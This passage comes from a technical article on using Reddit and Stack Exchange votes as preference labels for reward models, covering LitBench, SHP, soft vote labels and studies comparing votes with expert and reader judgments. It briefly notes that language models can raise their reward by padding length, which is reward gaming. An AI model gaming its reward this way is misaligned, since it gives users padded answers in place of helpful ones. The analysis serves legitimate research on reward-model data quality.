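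The team also tested their models on 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies. For each pair, five judges picked the reply they would rather send or receive. A weighted combination of the vote and reply models matched the judges' preferences 62.9% of the time. Adding a model that estimates how human a reply looks raised this to 79.2%. The vote and reply models had learned from comments that people wrote, so their training did little to teach them to penalize the faults of a 2020 chatbot. Comparing two machine replies may require different training data from comparing two human replies.

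### What LitBench adds

LitBench applies the timestamp rule to stories from r/WritingPrompts and adds several filters. Fein and colleagues took their training stories from a public collection of posts made before 2023. For the test set, they searched Reddit for posts similar to those in the 2018 WritingPrompts dataset and kept only stories from 2023 onwards, which makes it less likely that the models they tested had seen these stories in pretraining.

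They removed stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens. They then formed pairs in which the later story had more upvotes and led by at least 25%. Since the losing story has at least 10 upvotes, the winner needs at least 14. The upvote minimum removes stories that few people voted on, and the 25% margin removes near ties.

The preferred story was the longer one in 65.25% of the remaining pairs, so a model could have reached 65% accuracy by always picking the longer story. To prevent this, Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length and dropped pairs until longer and shorter winners were equally common at each size of difference. For example, if the winner was about 200 words longer in 1,000 pairs and about 200 words shorter in 500, they would drop 500 of the pairs with the longer winner. Given the original imbalance,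 this step must remove at least 30% of the pairs.

If readers do prefer longer stories, balancing the pairs by length prevents the model from learning that. Balancing is still sensible for a reward model, because adding words is one of the easiest ways for a language model to raise its reward. The timestamp rule may also cause some of the imbalance, if longer stories tend to appear later. Comparing the share of pairs in which the longer story wins before and after applying the rule would show how much.

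The finished dataset has 43,827 training pairs from 50,309 stories and 2,480 test pairs from 3,543 stories. Each training story appears in fewer than two pairs on average, so the model is less likely to memorize particular stories than if one thread supplied hundreds of pairs.

### Testing the filters

LitBench provides the best available test of these choices, because Fein and colleagues trained the same small model, with 1 billion parameters, on differently filtered pairs. They measured its accuracy on the LitBench test set:

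| Training data | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 10 upvotes and 25% margin, no timestamp rule | 395,000 | Levels off at 65% |
| Timestamp rule and margin, no length balancing | 1.03 million | Levels off at 70% |
| All filters | 43,827 | Above 70% |

The paper shows the last result only as a curve in a chart, where it ends above the other two. It reports 78% for its best reward model, but that is a version with 8 billion parameters, so comparing 78% with 65% and 70% would mix the effect of the filters with the effect of a larger model.

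The small model did best with the smallest set, about a ninth the size of the set built without the timestamp rule. The model trained without length balancing chose the longer of two stories most of the time. Both results support filtering pairs carefully over collecting as many as possible.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the timestamp rule, because the two larger sets differ in other ways too. The set of 1.03 million pairs applies the rule but appears to drop the minimum of 10 upvotes, and it is 2.6 times as large as the other. Size probably explains little of the five-point gain, since accuracy had stopped rising in both cases. Dropping the minimum should, if anything, have added noise, so the rule's effect may be larger than five points.

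A more serious limitation is that the test set was filtered the same way as the best training set. In every test pair the later story won, and length was balanced. A model trained on pairs with the same properties has an advantage on the test, even if those properties don't bring the labels closer to what a reader would choose. For example, if later stories differ in style from earlier ones, a model trained with the timestamp rule can learn that difference and score higher on the test.

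Random errors in the unfiltered labels would slow learning, but they should partly cancel out over 395,000 pairs. The model still levelled off at 65%, which suggests that the errors are systematic and that the model can learn them from the text. Short, quickly written stories that collect votes because they were posted first would produce this pattern. In a stronger test, readers would compare stories from pairs that each filter keeps and from pairs it discards. Fein and colleagues ran a reader study, but it used machine-written stories.

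In the 2026 version of the paper, Fein and colleagues also examined how winning and losing stories differ in the filtered data. They trained a small network to find 32 recurring differences, and a simple model using only these features picked the winner 61.2% of the time. Detailed inner thoughts and self-referential storytelling predicted a win, while sustained first-person narration was the strongest predictor of a loss among the listed features. Fein and colleagues read this as evidence that the labels reflect the quality of the writing. The result shows that the text helps predict the winner, but a dislike of first-person stories could just as well be this community's taste.

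The team's reading of 50 pairs supports this. Winning stories often had a surprising twist or a good joke, and losing ones often felt dry or confusing. Grammatical mistakes and incoherent plots didn't usually distinguish the two, perhaps because stories with these faults rarely get 10 upvotes.

### How large a gap to require

SHP includes pairs with any difference in score, and users can filter them further. The Stanford team suggests that pairs give a stronger training signal when one comment has at least twice the other's score. As an example, the team trained two versions of FLAN-T5-XL, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, on r/AskCulinary data. The first used all the pairs, while the second used only those that met this threshold, with at most five pairs per post.

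The second version was more accurate on test pairs with ratios below 3.5 and about as good on the rest. It did better on close pairs even though it had trained on none with a ratio below 2. Cleaner labels are a likely reason, but the limit of five pairs per post may also have contributed, since the team changed both at once. The result also comes from a single subreddit.

Stanford reports accuracy as a curve over the score ratio and recommends that others do the same, because large differences are easier to predict. A single figure can be misleading. Suppose a model is right on 65% of pairs with ratios below 2 and 80% of pairs with ratios of 2 or more, and the test set has equal numbers of each. Its accuracy is 72.5%. Removing the pairs with ratios below 2 raises that to 80% without any change to the model.

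A ratio is also a poor guide when scores are low. Scores of 4 and 2 have a ratio of 2 and pass the filter, while 40 and 21 fail it, even though the second pair is stronger evidence of a preference. Without the automatic points, and if nobody downvoted, the votes are 3 to 1 in the first pair and 39 to 20 in the second. If the two comments in each pair were equally good and had equal exposure, a split at least that uneven would occur 63% of the time in the first pair and about 2% of the time in the second.

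LitBench's minimum of 10 upvotes helps but doesn't solve this. If readers liked two stories equally, 24 upvotes would still split 14 to 10 or more unevenly about 54% of the time. Many losing stories in LitBench have scores near the minimum, so some of its labels probably reflect luck. A dataset builder could require a minimum difference in votes as well as a minimum ratio, or use a statistical test that accounts for both. None of these methods corrects for exposure, because a comment with ten times as many readers can lead by a large and statistically significant margin.

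### How many pairs to take from each thread

If each pair counts equally, a thread with 300 surviving pairs has 100 times the influence of a thread with three. The 300 pairs also repeat the same comments, so a model can lower its training loss by memorizing which comments in that thread tend to win. Stanford therefore suggests limiting the number of pairs per post and making fewer training passes through the data.

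The builder still has to decide which pairs to keep. Choosing the five with the largest score ratios may pair the thread's top comment with five different low-scoring comments. Random selection gives more variety but includes pairs with closer scores. The builder can also keep all the pairs and divide each one's weight by the number of pairs from its thread. This evens out the influence of threads, but the same comments still appear in many pairs.

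### Using vote counts as soft labels

Filtering either keeps a pair or discards it. A soft label keeps the pair but gives the preferred reply a probability below 100%, so that a pair with close vote counts has less influence. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) computes this probability from the two vote counts.

They treat the votes as repeated choices between two replies, where each voter picks the first with an unknown probability $\theta$. Before seeing any votes, they give $\theta$ a Beta$(c,c)$ distribution, which is symmetrical around one half. After $v_1$ votes for the first reply and $v_2$ for the second, the distribution becomes Beta$(v_1+c, v_2+c)$, and its mean is

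$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c}.$$

The constant $c$ acts like $c$ extra votes for each side, so it pulls the label towards one half when there are few real votes. Cho and colleagues set it to 1 and use SHP's scores as the vote counts. For B's 151 against A's 101,

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{151 + 1}{151 + 101 + 2} = \frac{152}{254} \approx 0.60.$$

The wrongly labelled pair, C over A, gets 122/224, or about 0.54. A pair with scores of 101 and 9 gets 0.91.

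The ordinary loss becomes a weighted sum over both possible outcomes. If $\Delta$ is the reward of the first reply minus that of the second, the new loss is

$$-\hat{\theta} \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-\hat{\theta}) \log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

With an ordinary label, $\hat{\theta}$ is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training can push the rewards apart without limit. With a soft label, the loss is lowest at

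$$\Delta = \log \frac{v_1 + c}{v_2 + c}.$$

The ideal gap is log(152/102), or 0.40, for B and A, and 0.18 for C and A. The target is almost the logarithm of the score ratio, so the method uses the same information as a ratio filter but adjusts the label gradually. The ideal reward for each comment is therefore $\log(\text{score} + c)$, apart from a constant, so the model learns to predict popularity on a logarithmic scale.

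Cho and colleagues call the general method VPO, for vote-based preference optimization, and its combination with DPO VDPO. They trained two language models on SHP and had GPT-4-Turbo compare each result with the model before preference training. One set of prompts came from SHP's 18 subreddits, 20 from each, and the other was AlpacaFarm, a set of 805 general instructions. The table also includes a version of DPO that gives every preferred reply the same soft label of 0.7, regardless of the votes:

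| Model | Labels | Win rate on SHP prompts | Win rate on AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | Ordinary DPO | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Always 0.7 | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | From votes (VDPO) | 53.4% | 57.1% |
| LLaMA 7B | Ordinary DPO | 42.1% | 32.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | Always 0.7 | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| LLaMA 7B | From votes (VDPO) | 51.8% | 55.4% |

For Pythia, the gains over ordinary DPO are smaller than the margins of error, which are about 2 points on the SHP prompts and 1.5 on AlpacaFarm. For LLaMA, the gains are large, mostly because ordinary DPO had made the model worse. A constant soft label undid most of that harm on AlpacaFarm. Using the votes may have helped further, but the result is better evidence for softening labels on noisy data than for this particular formula.

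When Cho and colleagues lowered $c$ from 1 to 0.3, Pythia's win rate on AlpacaFarm fell from 57.1% to 49.1%. This drop is hard to explain, because SHP's scores are all at least 2, and for such scores lowering $c$ changes each label by less than 0.04. Win rates may vary by several points between training runs, in which case many of the differences between methods are too small to interpret.

The formula also treats each vote as a choice between the two replies, although Reddit users vote on comments one at a time. B's net approval was three times A's, so if equal numbers of people had seen both, their scores would have been about three to one and the formula would have given B roughly 0.75. It gives C 0.85 over D, although D had the higher net approval. Soft labels reflect the uncertainty that comes from having few votes, but not the uncertainty about who saw the comments.

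Cho and colleagues suggest that their method gives less weight to engaging but unhelpful replies. Their example is a question from r/explainlikeimfive about why the same water feels different on the head and the body. One reply, with a score of 21, mentions that nerves are unevenly distributed and suggests searching for "human homunculus". Another, with a score of 9, explains at length how hair slows the water's heat. Cho and colleagues regard the first reply as less clear, but its soft label is 22/32, or 0.69, so the method weakens the preference for that reply without reversing it. A filter that requires the preferred reply to have at least twice the other's score would keep the pair at full strength.

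Soft labels can strengthen other biases too. In SHP, preferred replies are longer on average in pairs with large gaps than in pairs with small gaps (529 against 462 in the paper's measure of length). Since VPO gives large gaps more influence, models trained with it on SHP wrote longer answers than those trained with the usual labels. Balancing the pairs by length first, as LitBench does, should reduce this bias.

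### SHP-2

Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* (July 2023) extends the same approach to far more forums. It has 4.8 million pairs, over 12 times as many as the original, from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites. The new subreddits include forums on hiking, crochet, personal finance and film recommendations, where a good reply depends more on taste than in r/askscience.

The Reddit rules stayed much the same, but the team relaxed several of them for Stack Exchange because they considered its moderation stricter. A question there needs a score of only 5, and an answer can have any score except zero. Edited questions are allowed if the edit came before the answers. The team also set no cap on the number of answers from one question, since most questions have few.

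Including negative scores is the most useful change. The team reasoned that Stack Exchange users usually downvote answers for being wrong rather than offensive, so these answers can teach a reward model what a bad reply looks like. But negative scores make score ratios meaningless, because 3 divided by −1 doesn't measure the strength of a preference. Pairs with a negative score have to be filtered by the difference between the two scores instead.

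One of the dataset's Stack Exchange examples asks what to tell an author who wants to know whether you anonymously reviewed their paper. An answer with a score of 5 was posted more than six hours after one with a score of 2, so the pair satisfies the timestamp rule and has a score ratio of 2.5. Stack Exchange scores start at zero, so if nobody downvoted either answer, the label is based on only seven votes. Two equally good answers would split seven votes at least that unevenly 45% of the time.

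## Checking votes against individual judgments

Filtering out doubtful pairs doesn't show that the remaining labels match what a reader would choose. Testing that requires showing people the two replies without the scores and asking which is better. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test on Reddit answers in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. Their subject experts preferred the answer with more upvotes 62.4% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

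### Experts and Reddit voters

The team took questions posted on r/explainlikeimfive and r/AskHistorians in the second half of 2021. Each pair of answers contained a highly upvoted answer and either one with fewer upvotes or one written by a language model. The experts came from Upwork, a freelancing website, and had at least a bachelor's degree in their field. Of 35 candidates who took a paid trial, 13 qualified and agreed to continue.

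For each pair, an expert chose the better answer, noted whether the choice was difficult, and wrote a paragraph explaining it. This took 15 to 30 minutes. The experts also answered questions on a form about factual errors, irrelevant material and parts of the question an answer had ignored, so they probably read far more closely than most Reddit voters do.

| Field | Chose the higher-voted human answer | Experts | Chose the model over a highly voted human answer | Agreement among experts (κ) |
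|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 80% | 3 | 24.4% | 0.65 |
| Biology | 76.7% | 3 | 53.3% | 0.52 |
| Chemistry | 70% | 1 | 50% | – |
| Law | 60% | 1 | 90% | – |
| Economics | 60% | 2 | 90% | 0.40 |
| Physics | 50% | 2 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Technology | 40% | 1 | 60% | – |
| Average of fields | 62.4% | | 61.8% | |

The last column gives Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 if experts agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

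History had five pairs of human answers and the other fields had ten each, for a total of 65. Some fields had several experts, so the 65 pairs received 115 judgments. The 62.4% figure weights every field equally, while weighting every judgment equally gives 74 out of 115, or 64.3%.

Judgments of the same pair aren't independent, so the number of pairs is the better guide to precision. A rough 95% interval is

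$$0.624 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.624 \times 0.376}{65}} \approx 0.624 \pm 0.118,$$

or about 51% to 74%. At the bottom of that range, votes are hardly better than a coin. At the top, they match an expert about as often as OpenAI's paid annotators matched one another on the TL;DR summaries. The study can't tell us which is closer to the truth.

The data are even less informative about differences between fields. The 40% in technology comes from one person choosing the higher-voted answer in four of ten pairs, and the 80% in history comes from five pairs. If the true rate were 62% in every field, a technology result that low would still occur about 13% of the time.

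The study also tested plain vote counts. Xu and colleagues say only that the second answer had fewer upvotes, and they mention no timestamp rule or minimum vote gap. Labels that pass the filters in Stanford Human Preferences or LitBench may agree with experts more often.

Experts sometimes disagreed with one another too. When two or three judged the same pair, any two of them agreed about 80% of the time. That figure covers both kinds of pair, and agreement was higher when both answers were human, so a second expert probably matches the first a little more than 18 points more often than the votes do. A large part of the mismatch between votes and experts therefore has some cause other than disagreement among experts.

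Always choosing the longer answer matched the experts in 68% of 129 pairs, about as well as the votes did. The 129 pairs include those with a model's answer, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the votes may have given the researchers little information beyond what they could have got from a word count.

The written explanations suggest why a crowd and an expert might disagree. Xu and colleagues analyzed 50 explanations by experts and 50 by non-expert annotators from an earlier OpenAI project. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of theirs, and non-experts in 20. Completeness was the deciding factor for experts 12 times and for non-experts 6 times. Non-experts chose an answer for being short or specific more often than experts did. For both groups, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to follow.

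Even two physicists could weigh these qualities differently. When two compared answers about how a loudspeaker produces several frequencies at once, one rejected an analogy with ocean waves because water waves and sound waves move differently, while the other chose it because it was easy to picture. A Reddit voter who wanted a simple answer might well agree with the second physicist, and it's hard to call that a mistake. But all 100 explanations come from comparisons between a human answer and a model answer, so they don't directly show why experts rejected a higher-voted human answer.

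### A larger test with pictures

In *GuessTheKarma*, Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) ran a much larger test with images. Players of an online game saw two pictures from the same subreddit, with their titles but without their scores, and chose the one they preferred. In early 2017, 2,660 people made 20,674 choices across 400 pairs, or roughly 50 per pair.

The majority preferred the picture with the higher Reddit score in 68.0% of pairs, give or take 4.6 points. A single player's choice matched the Reddit score only 54.0% of the time. Both results are correct, because many majorities were narrow. If the average majority is a share $m$ of the players, and votes pick the majority's favourite 68% of the time whatever the size of the majority, a single player matches the votes with probability

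$$0.68m + 0.32(1-m).$$

Setting this to 0.54 gives $m \approx 0.61$. Two randomly chosen players would then agree at least 52% of the time, and somewhat more if some pairs were much more one-sided than others. So the votes may have matched a given player about as well as another player would have, which is a modest standard when tastes vary this much.

Agreement between the votes and individual judgments depended heavily on the size of the gap in scores. When one picture was in the top 5% of its subreddit and the other in the bottom half, the majority preferred the higher-scoring one nearly 90% of the time. Glenski and colleagues concluded that differences within the top quarter of scores meant little. But they had few pairs with a very large gap, and they left out pairs of two low-scoring pictures because testers found them too hard to judge.

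Scores also matched players' judgments better in smaller subreddits. This fits what we know about exposure, since a picture in a small forum has less competition for readers, but the comparison covers only eight subreddits. The players may not have shared the original voters' tastes, since many came from a forum about web games and saw the pictures months or years after the original votes.

The game also asked players to guess which picture had the higher score, and they were right 60.6% of the time. They could evidently tell, to some extent, that the crowd's taste differed from their own. *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* (2017) reports a similar guessing task with pairs of posts matched by time. People found the task possible but difficult. In one pair, 83% picked a cute rabbit with a score of 10 over an out-of-focus duck with a score of 115. A study of helpfulness shouldn't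 ask people what Reddit would like, because guessing the winner is a different task from choosing a favourite.

People can judge pictures in seconds without checking facts, so the 54% figure shouldn't be applied to answers about cooking or medicine, where readers may agree more. It is probably still true for those answers that a large gap in scores is more reliable than a small one, and that matching the majority's judgment is easier than matching one person's.

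### Models against top-voted answers

Researchers have more often compared highly upvoted Reddit answers with a model's answers than with other Reddit answers. In the study by Xu and colleagues, experts preferred answers by text-davinci-002, a 2022 version of GPT-3, to highly upvoted Reddit answers 61.8% of the time, averaged across fields with equal weight. Counting all 145 judgments equally lowers the figure to 53.8%, because historians made 45 of them and mostly preferred the human answers. Human answers to the history questions in these comparisons averaged 356 words, far more than in the other fields.

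Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had already reported a larger win on ELI5 in *WebGPT*. They trained GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and write an answer from them. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons selected one. Judges preferred the selected answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, with ties counted as half. Krishna and colleagues' system had scored 23% on the same measure.

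To make the comparison fairer, the researchers removed citations from the model's answers, because Reddit answers rarely cite sources. They also hired new judges who hadn't seen their detailed criteria and gave them only brief instructions. But the model still wrote in a different style from Reddit users, and the judges couldn't follow links in the Reddit answers, which may have made those answers look worse. Many ELI5 questions also attract only a few low-effort replies, so the top one may have had little competition.

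Nakano and colleagues put more trust in a second comparison, between the model's answers and answers with references that people wrote using the same browsing tool. Judges preferred the model's answers 56% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds across both comparisons, the people's answers would have beaten the top Reddit answers about 64% of the time. This estimate is rough because the judges and instructions differed, but it agrees with the TL;DR results, where judges also preferred hired writers' summaries to Reddit users'.

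These results come from language models far weaker than current ones, and they don't test the labels in a preference pair. Suppose a thread has a good answer with a score of 50 and a weaker one with a score of 20, and a model writes something better than both. The model beats the top-scoring answer, and it would still win if the two scores were swapped. Its win rate measures how good the top answer is, but a preference pair depends on the order of the two human answers. Testing the model against both answers would give some evidence about that order, because if vote labels are useful, the higher-scoring answer should be harder to beat.

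### Readers of machine-written stories

Fein and colleagues tested LitBench with readers, but on stories that had never been on Reddit. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their 8-billion-parameter reward model to select the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. Forty-six crowdworkers in the United States and Britain compared the stories, with 10 to 13 judging each pair. Readers chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41%.

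This is some evidence that a model can learn from votes some of what other readers like, but the effect is small for such extreme pairs. If the reward model's scores roughly follow a bell curve, the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 stories are about 4.7 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two stories chosen at random. A typical pair would probably have produced a result closer to an even split. With only 40 prompts, the 57% could also easily be off by six or seven points.

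The study tests the link between votes and readers' preferences only indirectly. For readers to choose the favourite, votes had to reflect what readers enjoy, the reward model had to learn this from human stories, and what it learned had to apply to stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. A weak result could come from a failure at any of these steps, so 57% doesn't mean that the vote labels are only 57% accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge among the models the team did not train, predicted the votes on LitBench's human stories 73% of the time but predicted these readers' choices no better than chance. A model that predicts votes on human stories may therefore not predict readers' choices between machine-written ones.

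A more direct test would be to show the crowdworkers pairs from LitBench itself, with the votes hidden. This would cost about the same and estimate how often the labels match a reader's choice.

### Votes and factual accuracy

An answer can seem helpful and still be inaccurate, which matters most for medical questions. In one highly upvoted answer that Xu and colleagues used, a Reddit user with a clotting disorder wrote that blood thinners help the body break down clots faster. The expert rejected it because blood thinners don't break down clots. A reader without medical training could easily find the answer personal, clear and convincing, and upvote it.

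One example can't show how often this happens, and researchers studying health advice on Reddit have often asked different questions. *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* reports quality ratings for discussions about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox on three sites. Reddit received the best possible rating 33 times, compared with 12 for Patient and 9 for Mumsnet. It also received the worst rating most often, 7 times, compared with 1 for Patient and 3 for Mumsnet. These ratings cover whole discussions, so they don't show whether the better comments within a discussion got more votes.

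*Identifying and Responding to Health Misinformation on Reddit Dermatology Forums* says that much of the advice from non-physicians on r/Dermatology is homeopathic or otherwise unsupported by evidence, and that users may falsely reassure someone about a suspicious mole. It presents this as background rather than as a measured result. *Exploring the Use of Social Media for Medical Problem Solving*, a study of r/medical_advice, describes earlier research on that forum as limited.

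Two answers to a simpler question may seldom differ in accuracy. Fan and colleagues found that 94.5% of the ELI5 answers they checked were correct. If two answers in a thread were each correct at that rate, independently of each other, only one would be correct in about 10% of pairs. Votes could favor the wrong answer in all of those pairs with little effect on an overall measure of preference. A study of accuracy should therefore have qualified raters identify these pairs without seeing the scores.

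### What noisy labels do to a test

If votes are an unreliable guide to readers' choices, a test set labelled by votes will also give a distorted picture of the models. Suppose one reply in each pair is the better one by the judgment we care about. The votes pick it with probability $a$ and a model picks it with probability $q$. If their errors are independent, a formula like the earlier one for mistaken ELI5 judges gives the rate at which the model and the votes agree:

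$$aq + (1-a)(1-q).$$

With $a = 0.62$ and $q = 0.80$, this comes to $0.496 + 0.076$, or about 57%, so a model that picks the better reply 80% of the time scores only slightly above chance.

| Votes pick the better reply | Agreement with votes if the model is right 60% of the time | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 52% | 57% | 62% |
| 80% | 56% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 58% | 74% | 90% |

Noise also shrinks the measured differences between models. Improving $q$ by 10 points raises the measured agreement by $10(2a-1)$ points, which is 2.4 when $a$ is 0.62. Detecting that improvement then takes about 17 times as many test pairs as it would with perfect labels.

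The same formula can correct for mistakes by the experts. By the calculation used for the TL;DR annotators, 80% agreement implies that an expert picks the better answer about 89% of the time. The votes would match such an expert 62.4% of the time if $a$ were about 0.66. Allowing for the experts' errors raises the estimate for votes by only a few points.

Independence is a strong assumption, and LitBench's results show how it can fail. Under the formula, no model can agree with the votes more often than the votes pick the better reply. Fein and colleagues report 78% agreement for their best reward model, so if the formula applies, LitBench's labels must match the target judgment at least 78% of the time. But the model trained on votes from the same forum, so it is quite possible that it learned to repeat some of the voters' errors, in which case the formula would not apply.

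Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, warn against assuming that a classifier's errors are independent of the errors in human labels. In their example, human labels are right 90% of the time. A perfect classifier would agree with 90% of the labels. A classifier that is right only 80% of the time would also agree with 90% of them if it repeated all the human errors and made its own errors on another 10% of items.

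Agreement with the votes is a much weaker measure of a model's judgment when we don't know how the model's errors overlap with the votes' errors. If the votes are right 62% of the time and the model 80%, they could agree as little as 42% of the time or as much as 82%. A model can therefore score high on vote-based pairs by judging well or by imitating the voters, and only comparing its choices with readers' individual judgments can distinguish the two.

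### A procedure for checking a dataset

Someone who wants to use vote-based pairs can run this comparison before training on them:

1. Decide whose judgment the votes should stand in for. For a cooking assistant that might be home cooks, while for medical accuracy it should be doctors.
2. Sample pairs from each subreddit and from several bands of score ratio, such as below 1.5, 1.5 to 2, 2 to 4, and above 4. Take one pair per thread. Include some pairs that the filter would discard, so that you can see whether it improves the labels.
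3. Hide the scores, usernames, posting times and original order, and randomize which reply comes first. Remove notes such as "Edit: thanks for all the upvotes", which would give the result away.
4. Have at least three people judge each pair independently.
5. Ask which reply is more helpful. Separately, ask whether each reply is accurate, and let raters say that they don't know.
6. Measure how often the votes match a rater and how often two raters match each other on the same pairs.

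A few heavy voters cast most of the votes that He and colleagues studied, so a study could test whether votes match voters' individual judgments by recruiting only people who vote a lot. The raters shouldn't see each other's choices, because that would reintroduce the herding the study is meant to avoid.

Separate questions help because an overall preference leaves each rater to decide what counts. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts rank long research reports by overall quality, with ties allowed, and found that the experts agreed only 55% of the time. The paper lists agreement of 68% to 84% for similar benchmarks. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are good enough for ranking whole systems, but that checking a particular quality requires a question about that quality. Rater agreement also has to be measured on the same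 pairs as the votes, because it varies enough between benchmarks that a figure borrowed from another task could be 20 points off.

For the last step, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the votes against each rater separately and averaging the results when the question is a matter of taste. They advise against combining the raters into a majority and counting how often the votes match it. If 60% of people prefer one reply, a label that picks that reply matches 60% of readers, but it would match the majority of a very large panel every time. When there is a fact to check, such as whether a drug dissolves clots, they recommend comparing the labels with the fact itself.

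Suppose the votes favour reply A, and two raters choose A while the third chooses B. The votes match 2/3 of the raters, and 1/3 of the pairs of raters agree. The vote agreement $V$ is the average of the first fraction over all the reply pairs, and the rater agreement $R$ is the average of the second.

If $V$ is close to $R$, the votes are about as good a substitute for a reader's judgment as another reader's would be. $V$ can also be higher than $R$, because votes pool many opinions. The TL;DR annotators agreed 72% of the time, so a perfect label could reach a $V$ of about 83%. If $V$ is well below $R$, the votes either measure something other than what the raters care about or are too noisy to use without stricter filtering.

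The number of pairs depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a 95% interval of plus or minus $w$ around $V$, with one rater per pair,

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times V(1-V)}{w^2}.$$

If $V$ is about 0.65, estimating it to within 5 points takes about 350 pairs, and to within 3 points about 970. A sample of 350 is also roughly enough to tell 62% from 72%, since the usual formula for comparing two independent proportions gives 343 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The 65 pairs of human answers in the 2023 expert study are enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 23 points or more.

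Adding raters improves precision less efficiently than adding pairs. If κ is about 0.5, as it was for the biologists and physicists, using three raters per pair instead of one reduces the number of pairs needed from 350 to about 230, but doubles the number of judgments. Extra raters are still worth having, because $R$ can't be measured with only one.

A study with 350 pairs in each of four ratio bands and three raters per pair needs 4,200 judgments. At the $3.25 per judgment that Xu and colleagues paid, this would cost about $13,700. That rate is low for work that takes up to half an hour. At the $31 an hour that Hwang and colleagues paid, with about 22 minutes per judgment, the cost would be closer to $49,000, about a tenth of the price Lambert gives for a typical human data contract. Ordinary readers judging short replies for helpfulness would work faster and cost less.

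The 1,400 pairs can also show in which subreddits votes fail to match readers' judgments. Splitting them evenly over the 18 subreddits in Stanford Human Preferences gives about 78 pairs per subreddit, with an interval of roughly plus or minus 11 percentage points for each. That is too wide to rank the subreddits, but narrow enough to find one where votes match readers' judgments no better than chance.

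## What models learn from vote-based pairs

Developers rarely compare votes with readers' judgments before training. They usually test the trained model instead, either on votes it hasn't seen or on tasks unrelated to Reddit. Reward models predict votes fairly well, but Reddit pairs have mostly brought small gains on general tests, and pairs from other sources have often done better.

### Predicting held-out votes

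Stanford's SteamSHP reward model picks the preferred reply in 72.8% of test pairs in its 3-billion-parameter version and 72.0% in its 780-million-parameter version. Both versions were also trained on individual judgments collected by Anthropic, so if the test pairs include those judgments, the scores don't measure vote prediction alone. Stanford tells users to expect 72–73% accuracy from a 3-billion-parameter model trained only on SHP, with results for single subreddits between 65% and 80%. These figures exclude pairs that don't fit into 512 tokens, and therefore many of the longest answers.

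A model almost four times as large gained less than one point. The labels may limit accuracy, because SHP includes pairs separated by a single vote. A gap that small can be due to chance, which no model can predict from the text.

Fein and colleagues compared reward models trained on LitBench with general-purpose language models that simply read two stories and picked one:

| Model | Trained on LitBench | Accuracy |
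|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, reward model | Yes | 78% |
| Best model that answers "A" or "B" | Yes | 78% |
| The same type, writing out its reasoning first | Yes | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 58% |

Training on votes raised a small Llama model's accuracy by about 20 points, putting it ahead of much larger models. The judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released far stronger models since. So the five-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weak evidence of how a current model would do.

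Written reasoning lowered accuracy. Fein and colleagues suggest that it adds noise when a model judges stories. Another possible cause is that the models learned from reasoning written by GPT-4.1, which itself predicted only 70% of the votes.

The untrained judges' scores also depend on the prompt. Fein and colleagues wrote several prompts, some asking which story had better imagery, tension or insight, and others asking which would get more upvotes on Reddit. For each family of models, they kept the prompt that worked best on 500 validation pairs. A judge with a high score may therefore be good at judging stories or good at guessing what Reddit users like.

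The same ambiguity affects every accuracy figure for votes, and even predicting votes perfectly wouldn't guarantee that a model picks helpful answers. A model that always picked the higher-voted answer would have agreed with Xu and colleagues' experts only 62.4% of the time.

### Votes first, annotators second

A reward model that only roughly matches readers' preferences could still be a useful starting point. If it has learned from votes what tends to separate good replies from bad ones, it may need fewer comparisons from paid annotators. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic tested this idea, preference pretraining, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They trained pretrained language models on many cheap pairs, then fine-tuned them on a small set of labels for a particular task.

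The cheap pairs came from three sources:

| Source | Text labelled as better | Text labelled as worse | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | The comment with more upvotes | Another reply at the same point in the thread | 1.1 million |
| Stack Exchange | The answer with the higher score | Another answer to the question | 5.8 million |
| Wikipedia | A section after an editor undid suspected vandalism | The vandalized version | 1.4 million |

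For each Reddit post, Askell and colleagues sampled two chains of comments that were identical except for the last comment. The pairs can therefore come from deep inside a conversation, whereas SHP uses only direct replies to the post. They removed bots and deleted comments and kept about 50 subreddits they considered high-quality. These included r/explainlikeimfive and r/AskHistorians, but also r/Showerthoughts and r/mildlyinteresting, where good comments are often funny. They do not mention controlling for posting time.

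For Stack Exchange, the team scored each answer by rounding $\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$ to the nearest whole number and adding one point if the asker had accepted it. Two answers formed a pair only if their scores differed. This makes 12 and 20 upvotes a tie, since both round to 4, but treats 1 and 3 upvotes as different.

 

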